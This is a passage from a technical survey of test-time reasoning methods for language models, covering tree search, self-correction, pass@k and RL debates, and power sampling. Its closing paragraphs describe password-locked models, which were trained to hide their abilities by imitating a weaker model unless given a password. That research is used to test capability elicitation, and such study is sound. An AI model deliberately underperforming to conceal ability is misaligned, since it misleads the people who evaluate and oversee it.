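One long chain of thought can have a very large advantage over many short attempts when each step depends on the one before. *Let Me Think!* (2025) compared small models trained on full search traces with models trained on short solutions to the same graph problems. The short-solution models needed exponentially many samples to match one long chain. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 carried out a long series of simple steps. A vote that used as many tokens as a chain of thought was only slightly more accurate than answering without reasoning,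 and far less accurate than the chain. If a task takes fifty dependent steps, many short attempts may all stop too early, and a vote among them can't supply the missing steps.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the opposite on math benchmarks. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain extended by repeatedly telling the model to wait and think more. But this way of lengthening a chain makes the model continue after it has finished, which could lead it to abandon a correct answer. A model that has learned to use a long budget may not have this problem, so the finding doesn't contradict *L1*.

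*ParaThinker* (2025) found that extending a single chain of reasoning beyond 32,000 tokens didn't make a small model more accurate on competition math. Training the model to write several lines of reasoning in parallel and then combine them still improved its accuracy. This method beat a majority vote by an average of 4.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0% for one with 7 billion.

*Reasoning Cache* (2026) moved that limit with a program that has a model alternate between reasoning and summarizing, so that it can continue for much longer than a single response would allow. With a small model trained for this, spending 256,000 tokens in sequence gave significantly higher accuracy on olympiad problems than voting among 16 responses of 16,000 tokens each. Voting improved this method too, but reasoning for longer helped more than adding votes. Because the program runs many calls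 and carries summaries between them, its score measures the scaffold as well as the model.

In these experiments, the best use of a fixed budget was usually to let the model reason at greater length until that stopped helping, and then to draw more samples. A tree search has to beat that baseline, which is much stronger than the short reasoning chains used in 2023.

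## Experiments that remove or replace one part of the search

When a tree search beats a simpler method at the same budget, researchers use ablations to try to identify which part of the search was responsible. They keep the model, problems and budget the same, remove or replace one component, and attribute the change in score to that component.

### Why the parts don't add up

Suppose a search succeeds only when the proposer model finds a correct solution and the evaluator then picks it. A weak proposer finds a correct solution to 40% of problems and a strong one to 80%. When a correct solution has been found, a weak evaluator picks it 50% of the time and a strong one 90%. The search's score is the product of the two rates.

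| | Weak evaluator | Strong evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposer | 20% | 36% |
| Strong proposer | 40% | 72% |

Upgrading only the proposer adds 20 points to the weak system's score, and upgrading only the evaluator adds 16. Upgrading both adds 52, more than the sum of 36. In an ablation, which starts from the strong system, weakening only the proposer lowers the score by 36 points and weakening only the evaluator lowers it by 32. These losses sum to 68, more than the 52-point difference between the two systems. Each part adds more when the other is strong, so neither has a fixed share of the gain.

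In Yao and colleagues' crossword results, the losses from removing individual parts also add up to more than the total gain. ToT got 44 percentage points more words right than CoT, but removing backtracking lowered its score by 40 points and removing pruning lowered it by 18.5. The two parts depend on each other because pruning helps decide when the program goes back.

The measured effect of removing a component also depends on what replaces it. In Wang and colleagues' runs of the Game of 24, replacing GPT-4 as the evaluator with GPT-3.5 lowered the score by four points, while replacing it with random choice lowered it by 72. Removing a component also frees part of the budget. Evaluation used most of the budget in that search, so a fair test without an evaluator would allow several times as many proposals.

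### How accurate the evaluator has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) varied the evaluator's accuracy and compared three ways of using its scores. An open model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for the math problems in GSM8K. The simplest method was best-of-N with five samples. In iterative correction, the model revised its program for up to ten rounds, and the evaluator chose which version to revise next. The tree search built a program one query clause or one line of Python at a time. It had the model complete each unfinished program and gave each step the score of its best completion.

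In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues built an artificial evaluator from the correct answers and randomly inverted a chosen share of its scores. Best-of-N improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. Tree search did worse than both other methods when the evaluator's accuracy was 80% or less, but it improved sharply at 90% and began to beat them.

Tree search probably needs a more accurate evaluator than best-of-N does, because it relies on the scores at every step rather than once. Suppose a step is a dead end and all five of its completions are wrong. If the evaluator inverts 20% of its scores, there is a 67% chance that it scores at least one completion as correct. This gives the dead end a top score, so the search can follow it even when a good step was available. With 10% of scores inverted, the chance of this error is still 41%.

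Chen and colleagues then used real models as evaluators. Accuracy in the table is how often the evaluator gave the higher score to the correct program in a pair.

| Evaluator | Benchmark | Accuracy | Best-of-N | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Spider | 67.0% | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Bird | 64.3% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 72.1% | 47.0% | 37.0% | 50.0% |
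| GPT-3.5 shown the program's output | Spider | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-3.5 shown the program's output | Bird | 89.2% | 22.3% | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 shown the program's output | GSM8K | 76.5% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Perfect | Spider | 100% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Perfect | Bird | 100% | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| Perfect | GSM8K | 100% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% |

Running each program and showing GPT-3.5 the output raised its accuracy as an evaluator of database queries to about 90%, the level at which tree search had started to beat best-of-N in the simulation. Tree search still didn't reliably beat best-of-N. It probably needs a real evaluator to be more than 90% accurate, because a real evaluator tends to repeat a mistake on similar programs, while the simulated errors were random.

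The comparison also favored tree search because it had a larger budget. With the improved GPT-3.5 evaluator, tree search took 263 seconds per Bird question, while best-of-N took 18. Gains over best-of-N were statistically significant only with the perfect evaluator, for both tree search and iterative correction on Spider but only for iterative correction on Bird.

Chen and colleagues examined questions that best-of-N got right and a more elaborate method got wrong. On Spider, the evaluator had scored a wrong query above a correct one in 29 of the 37 such failures by iterative correction and 17 of the 28 by tree search. In 15 of the 29 iterative correction cases, the model had written the correct query and then replaced it.

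Even a perfect evaluator of finished programs may not guide a tree search, because early in the search every completion can be wrong, which gives every step a score of zero. Iterative correction solved 25 Bird questions that tree search missed. In 12 of them, tree search had picked the wrong step from several with equal scores.

Evaluation is harder in ToT in one respect, because the evaluator scores unfinished solutions directly. In early tests, Chen and colleagues found that models struggled to do this with programs. Models also have trouble scoring unfinished number puzzles. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (2025) includes a Game of 24 example in which a model gave its highest score to 6, 9 and 10, which can't make 24. ToT had some protection against such mistakes because it kept five candidates at each step, whereas Chen and colleagues' search always extended the single unfinished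 program with the highest score.

### Replacing the model's verdicts with a checker

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati had GPT-4 answer a problem, criticize its answer and try again with the whole history in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. They then replaced GPT-4's verdicts and criticism with those of an oracle checker. Finally, they removed the criticism and kept only the checker's verdicts, so the program repeated the original prompt until an answer passed.

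The experiments used the 100 Game of 24 puzzles from the ToT study and 100 problems from each of several other tasks, including graph coloring and Blocksworld. In graph coloring, no two connected points may have the same color. In Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves to rearrange blocks.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% |
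| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% |
| Checker reports only right or wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% |
| Checker reports the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% |
| Same prompt up to 15 times, with checker | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| Same prompt up to 25 times, with checker | 42% | 44% | 72% |
| Majority vote among 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% |

On the Game of 24, GPT-4's score fell from 5% to 3% when it checked its own answers, but rose to 42% with 25 plain attempts and a checker. At 15 attempts, prompting with feedback scored eight to ten points higher than repeating the same prompt. However, each prompt with feedback included all the earlier attempts, for a total of 105 repeated attempts over 15 rounds. Making 25 fresh attempts solved more puzzles than 15 rounds with feedback and may well have used less compute.

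Blocksworld is an exception to Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the feedback matters little. Naming the first error raised the Blocksworld score from 60% to 87%, 19 points above the score for 15 plain attempts. GPT-4 could evidently use a specific correction to a plan, though it gained almost nothing from one on the other two tasks.

GPT-4's mistakes as a checker explain much of this pattern. In a separate test, it rejected 15% of correct Blocksworld plans, 21% of correct Game of 24 equations and 96% of correct colorings. When the program rejects a correct answer, it asks for another one, which is often wrong.

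GPT-4 also accepted 10% of the wrong equations in that test. With these error rates, the imperfect-checker formula predicts a score of about 26% after 15 independent attempts at equally hard puzzles, far above the actual 3%. Differences in difficulty explain only part of the gap. GPT-4 may have been worse at rejecting its own wrong equations than at rejecting those in the test, and its faulty criticism may have made later attempts worse.

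GPT-4's judgment was good enough for a 74% score in ToT but reduced the score in this experiment on the same puzzles. ToT needed only a rough ranking of unfinished solutions, whereas here GPT-4 had to give a yes or no on a finished equation, and the program stopped at the first yes.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) isolated the checker's effect in a shorter loop. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as one was correct. In the other, the model's own review determined whether it kept its answer.

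| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Corrected, with answer key | Corrected, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

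Every score rose when the program used the answer key and fell when it didn't. The key can't lower a score, because with it the program never asks the model to revise a correct answer. GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions per benchmark, so its smaller changes could be chance.

The answer key also makes guessing effective on CommonsenseQA. Each question has five options, so someone who guessed among the remaining four, twice if necessary, would fix half of the wrong answers. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%. The models actually scored 89.7% and 85.5%, respectively, so their gains are little evidence that either could correct its reasoning.

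Huang and colleagues also found a case where a poor baseline prompt explained the gain from correction. An earlier study had asked a model to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the correction prompt asked the model to look for missing words. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, correction raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they changed the first prompt to ask for every word, the model used 81.8% before correction and 75.1% after.

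All these results come from models released in 2023. Developers now train reasoning models to check their work as they go, so current models may be much better at correcting themselves. Using an answer key to decide when to stop would still raise their scores.

### When the model writes the search program

*Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) goes further and removes the model from the search. The model writes two functions for each type of problem. One lists every state that can be reached in a single move, and the other tests whether a state is a solution. An ordinary breadth-first or depth-first search then uses these functions to solve each problem without calling the model again.

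In the Game of 24, the first function should turn 6 and 4 into 24, 2, −2 and every other possible result. The second should accept 24 alone but reject 24 and 1, because the player has not used the 1. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026) calls a function sound if everything it returns or accepts is correct, and complete if it misses nothing. When both functions are sound and complete, breadth-first search finds a solution to every Game of 24 puzzle that has one, which ToT does not guarantee.

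| | ToT, breadth 5 | Thought of Search |
|---|---|---|
| What the model provides | steps and verdicts for each puzzle | code for the whole game |
| Model calls for 100 puzzles | about 10,900 | a few |
| Can miss an existing solution | yes | not if the code is sound and complete |
| Puzzles solved | 69% to 74% | 100% |

The ToT call count uses Sel and colleagues' figure of 109 per puzzle. At that rate, ToT would need nearly 149,000 calls for all 1,362 puzzles on the website, while Thought of Search would need no more than it did for the first hundred. Katz and colleagues report 100% accuracy on all four types of problem they tested. They estimate that the rival methods would need hundreds of thousands of calls and be much less accurate.

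Katz and colleagues had a human expert help their model correct its code. Cao and colleagues replaced the expert with automatic tests and allowed at most ten calls per function. On five types of problem, most of the models they tested produced code with 100% accuracy in at least one of five trials, though a single trial may do worse.

The 100% score mainly shows that a model can write the rules of a game as code. The computer then tries the combinations, which takes no insight because the puzzle is so small. The comparison with ToT therefore doesn't measure how much ToT's own program contributed, since that program contains none of the game's arithmetic and depends on the model for every legal move.

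A tree-search score can understate what a model can do. A model that solves three quarters of the puzzles with tree search might solve all of them by writing a program. But this approach works only when someone can define the legal moves and the goal in code, and when the search space is small enough for an ordinary algorithm. It offers no obvious way to plan a coherent piece of prose.

### Changing the search rule or the budget

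Three studies from 2026 show how much the search rule can affect a score. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared two searches on math problems, using Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The first, DPTS, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The second, SSDP, merges steps that appear to mean the same thing and permanently discards the unexplored continuations of the step it removes. The table shows how often each search returned any answer, right or wrong, with a limit of 3,000 or 10,000 tokens.

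| Benchmark and model | DPTS, 3k tokens | DPTS, 10k tokens | SSDP, 3k tokens | SSDP, 10k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500, 3B | 29.4% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 81.8% |
| Math500, 8B | 26.0% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 50.0% | 69.7% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K, 8B | 67.4% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 93.6% |

With the 8B model and a 3,000-token limit, DPTS returned no answer on 74% of the Math500 problems. It often ran out of tokens before it had generated enough trial continuations for its statistics to be useful. These problems count as failures on a benchmark, although the model might have solved some of them in a single response. With the 3B model, DPTS's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5% as the limit increased to 10,000 tokens.

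SSDP, by contrast, ran out of steps to extend, so it used about 2,000 tokens on average whatever the limit. On GSM8K with the 3B model and a limit of 3,000 tokens, 1,308 of the 1,319 searches ended this way. A higher limit couldn't help because the program had already discarded the alternatives.

The search rule can also distort comparisons between models. SSDP scored 23.7% on GSM8K with the 3B model and 56.6% with the 8B model. Mahila and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's steps score as more similar under the merging rule, so a fixed similarity threshold discards more of them. If so, part of the 33-point gap comes from the threshold. With DPTS on Math500, the smaller model returned an answer slightly more often than the larger one at every budget.

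A search can also get worse even when it uses its whole budget. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested a search modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each task and trained a second network to score unfinished solutions. Their variant, ReSCALE, used the same models but changed how the program chose which steps to explore.

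| Task | Search | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Standard | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K | ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24 | Standard | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24 | ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the standard search's score leveled off and then fell three points, although the large budget used more than twice as many tokens as the medium one. The drop on the Game of 24 is small enough to be noise. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that the standard search kept returning to a few steps and explored the others too little, and that a larger budget made this imbalance worse.

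ReSCALE uses Sequential Halving to spread its search budget more evenly. With eight candidate steps and a budget of 24 trial continuations, each candidate first gets one continuation. The best four then get two more each, and the best two get four more each. ReSCALE also adds random Gumbel noise when it chooses the initial candidates. In an ablation on GSM8K, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Removing Sequential Halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

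The same study contains good evidence for tree search. On Game of 24, the standard tree search solved 84.3% of puzzles using 2,000 to 4,000 tokens per puzzle, while best-of-N with 32 samples and the same scoring network solved 54.1% using about 2,500. Tree search had a much smaller lead on GSM8K, where best-of-N scored 53.4%. The tree therefore helped a lot on a puzzle where an early wrong step can make a solution impossible, but little on ordinary word problems.

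Another way to improve a search is to replace the model's verdicts on states with the probabilities it assigns to steps. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) does this by adapting Levin Tree Search. The program divides each state's depth by the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to it, then extends the state with the lowest result. A state reached by two steps with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 2 / 0.2 = 10, while a state reached by one step with a probability of 0.15 scores 1 / 0.15 = 6.7. The program would extend the second state first, even though its single step was less likely than either of the other two.

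Pendurkar and Sharon compared this rule with depth-first search under the same limit on model queries. Levin Tree Search scored higher in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task and tied in the other. The largest difference was on PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions, where Llama 3.1 8B solved 70.4% with Levin Tree Search and 49.0% with depth-first search.

Replacing depth-first search with Levin Tree Search changes two things at once. Depth-first search uses one query to generate each thought and another to evaluate it. Levin Tree Search skips the evaluation query, so it can generate twice as many thoughts with the same number of queries. It also compares states across the whole tree, while depth-first search can get stuck in one branch. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed. Someone choosing a method mainly needs to know the combined effect, but that effect can't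 all be credited to a better order of exploration.

Much of what a search generates may also be redundant. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that most continuations from the same state were near-duplicates, so they used fewer branches wherever the candidate steps looked alike. With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, this cut a Monte Carlo tree search's token use from about 134,000 to 14,000 per problem, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. A large token count therefore doesn't mean that a problem required that much search.

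### How much of the score belongs to the model

These experiments make it hard to treat a tree-search score as a property of the model. The same Llama model solved 49% or 70% of the logic questions depending on the search, and a larger budget could raise a score, leave it unchanged or lower it. A score may stop rising because of the search rule, so a plateau doesn't show that the model has reached the limit of its ability.

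In ToT, the model proposes every step and judges which ones are promising, and a model that does both well is showing real ability. A person who solves a crossword by trying words and erasing them has still solved it. The model swaps on the Game of 24 support this view, since using a weaker model to propose steps cut the score by around 40 points. Levin Tree Search also supports it, because its guidance comes entirely from probabilities that the model already computes.

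Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 could write a correct equation within 25 attempts for 42% of the puzzles. Its 3% score without the checker suggests that it often couldn't recognize a correct equation. Because the puzzles are so small, some of the correct equations may also have been lucky guesses.

Measuring proposing and judging separately would support more precise claims. For example, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo chose the correct program from a pair 94% of the time on GSM8K but only about 76% of the time on the two database benchmarks. A single search score would not show that difference, which affects whether tree search is worth trying on a new task.

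## Experiments on what the model could already do

A search may find a right answer because the model could already solve the problem and the search gave it better conditions, or because a selector picked a lucky attempt out of hundreds. The benchmark score can be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have compared models before and after training, changed only how a model samples text, and hidden known abilities in models to see which methods recover them.

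*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it respond that way. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't provide the ability itself. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French-English dictionary isn't.

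By this standard, GPT-4 arguably had the ability in 2023 to solve most of the hard Game of 24 puzzles. It solved 71% of them in one call with the Algorithm of Thoughts prompt, which contains no information about the puzzle being solved. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because someone may later find a better prompt.

### Why one success in many attempts proves little

Pass@k rises with k even for a model that only guesses, so a high pass@k doesn't by itself show a hidden ability. Many of the experiments below use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The table shows how often pure guessing would succeed on the AIME and on a four-option multiple-choice test.

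| Attempts | AIME | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 99% |
| 256 | 23% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 100% |

A model that could solve 40% of AIME problems and guessed at random on the rest would score about 78% with 1,024 attempts per problem. Real models probably guess better than this because they favor plausible numbers.

Correct reasoning is better evidence of ability than a correct answer, because a lucky guess rarely comes with a valid derivation. Repeated success is also hard to attribute to luck, since random guessing on an AIME problem would produce two or more correct answers in a hundred attempts only 0.5% of the time. Success on problems published after the model's training data ended is even stronger evidence, because the model can't have memorized those answers.

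### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The main dispute about pass@k concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. GRPO, the most common version, samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The model before this training is called the base model. If training only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent, it should catch up with the trained model when given enough attempts.

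In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning. They took up to 128 samples per problem on some math benchmarks and up to 1,024 on others. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, two strong trained models led by nearly 30 points with one attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew.

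Guessing can't easily explain all of these results. The curves for coding problems followed the same pattern, and it is nearly impossible for a program to pass a set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a filtered set of AIME problems, the counts were five of six and four of six, but six problems are too few for a firm comparison.

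The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

Longer training made the narrowing worse. The next table shows how Qwen2.5-7B performed on 821 competition problems during GRPO training on 2,000 others from the same collection.

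| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so most of the later improvement was specific to the training set. The loss at 256 attempts may come from repeated training on too few problems, and there was hardly any loss with less training. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts on the new problems, and all six did so on MATH-500.

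### Counting only answers with correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that ordinary pass@k gives base models too much credit for lucky answers. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, using up to 1,024 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

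Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained model. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and another competition set, AMC23, the base model found correct solutions within a few tries, so training made less difference. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training brought no improvement.

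The weak point of CoT-Pass@K is its judge, which can accept flawed reasoning. Suppose a model reaches a right answer through flawed reasoning in 1% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 10% of those. Each attempt then has a 0.1% chance of wrongly counting as a success, and the chance of at least one such error in 1,024 attempts is 64%. CoT-Pass@K therefore has the same problem as pass@k, though less so. Wen and colleagues reduced the risk by also reporting a strict version in which every verdict had to be positive, and the trained model still scored well. But a reasoning model used as a judge may also be biased toward the fuller style of a trained model and reject some terse but valid solutions from the base model.

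They also proved that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely, provided that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are correct, and that correct chains give the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. The average reward is 0.26. Correct chains average 0.64 above it and flawed chains 0.16 below it, so training favors the correct ones and can improve reasoning even though the program checks only answers. The proof doesn't show that training creates new reasoning, because a model has to write some correct chains before training can favor them.

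### The crossing point on newer models

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on newer models. They tested Qwen3 base models and their GRPO-trained versions on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 512 samples per problem.

| Attempts | 4B base | 4B trained | 8B base | 8B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
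| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

The curves cross between 128 and 256 attempts, but guessing could have a large effect there. If the 4B base model had only guessed at random on the problems it hadn't solved within 64 attempts, it would have gained about 10 points from another 192 attempts, but it actually gained 18. The trained model would have gained about 8 points from random guessing and gained nearly 10. The base model also had more chances to hit the right number by luck because its answers varied more, with 9.4 different final answers per 16 responses compared with 8.0 for the trained model.

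The two models also use different amounts of compute for the same number of attempts. In a smaller run on the same problems, the 4B base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's averaged 6,504. At those lengths, 128 base attempts use about as many tokens as 64 trained ones, and the base model scores 52.5% to the trained model's 51.9%. Measured by output tokens, the base model catches up by 64 trained attempts, about a quarter of the number at which the curves cross when scores are plotted against attempts.

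Not every experiment shows a crossing. Wen and colleagues cite a model trained on math and code that had a higher pass@k than its starting model for up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting gap on recent coding problems. They also cite a study that found the usual crossing on math but different patterns on complex puzzles. One explanation they relay is that earlier experiments used a single subject and stopped before the model had explored enough. The longer run by Yue and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it used only 2,000 problems from one subject.

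There is good evidence that reinforcement learning often makes a model's existing solutions more reliable, but much weaker evidence that it never adds new ones. Training on another model's solutions is a clearer case of added ability. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek R1 scored well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve.

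### Getting more from a base model by sampling alone

If a base model can already produce good solutions, a better sampling method might find them without training or a checker. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power α (they used α = 4) and rescales the results to sum to one. This makes likely responses much more likely.

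Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, while lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model has four possible responses. One begins with A and has a probability of 40%, and the other three begin with B and have 20% each. Ordinary sampling starts with A 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.25 weights the first tokens by 0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B, so it starts with A 16% of the time. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 weights the whole responses, giving 0.4⁴ for A and 3 × 0.2⁴ for B, so it starts with A 84% of the time. It can therefore favor a less likely first step that leads to a better continuation.

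Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du used an approximation called Metropolis-Hastings:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program accepts or rejects the rewritten version.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the response ends.

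If x is the current text and x′ the rewritten one, the probability of accepting x′ is

min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)])

Here p is the base model's probability for a text, and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The rule uses no answer key or outside judge.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
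|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling closed 87% of the gap between the ordinary Qwen model and the trained one. Most of that gain came from lowering the temperature, a much simpler change that closed 67% of the gap with no extra computation. Power sampling generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Its wins over the trained models on HumanEval are less impressive than they look, because GRPO had trained those models only on math. GRPO left Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming than before, so that model was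 easy to beat.

Faster versions followed. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed of the original sampler, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports equal or better scores without the original's repeated rewriting.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, questioned why these methods work. They found that at realistic budgets the samplers don't come close to the intended distribution and mostly keep the text to which the model assigns the highest probability. A much simpler program did almost as well. It generated 16 responses in parallel, and every 64 tokens it replaced all but the four most likely with copies of those four. With Qwen2.5-7B, this program scored 70.0% on MATH-500, compared with 70.6% for the faster sampler and 63.1% for low temperature alone. Choosing among 16 finished responses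 by highest average log-probability per token gave 67.2%, and choosing by highest total probability gave 62.6%.

This program is a beam search that uses the model's own probabilities as the evaluator. It suggests that a search can improve a model's answers by using information the model already has. Selecting only among finished responses seems to work less well, since *Scalable Power Sampling* also found that choosing the most likely one did consistently worse than power sampling.

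Power sampling also seems to have limits on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that it closed only 18% to 27% of the gap to trained models on MATH-500. On AIME it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Their baseline already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6, which left less to gain. Their trained models may also have been harder to match than the trained Qwen model in Karan and Du's study, which wrote only 671 tokens per response on MATH-500 and so had learned little of the long reasoning that helps on hard problems.

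### How much one word can change

Zhang and colleagues also tried to locate the difference between the base model and the trained one. The trained 4B model almost always began its answers with the word "Alright". When the researchers forced the base model to begin with the same word and let it generate the rest itself, its single-attempt AIME score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. That rise is 35% of the gain from training. One word can't teach a model any mathematics, so the extra ability must have been there already. However, the 3.2-point rise is modest, and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs.

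In another experiment, both models read the same text at every step. Where their most likely next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's token, and otherwise it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but the score rose to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

The 4% of tokens taken from the trained model come to about 250 in a typical response. That is enough to carry a lot of guidance, so the base model may not have been able to produce the other 96% without them. The added tokens also nearly doubled the length of the responses, which gave the base model more room to reason. When a fixed rule imitated the trained model's visible habits by inserting "Wait" into the base model's reasoning, the score fell to 4.5%. The trained model determined when to pause and what to write next, and the experiment can't show whether the base model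 could have done this with a better prompt.

### Abilities that experimenters hid on purpose

Nobody knows in advance which abilities an ordinary model has. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. A model's score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover.

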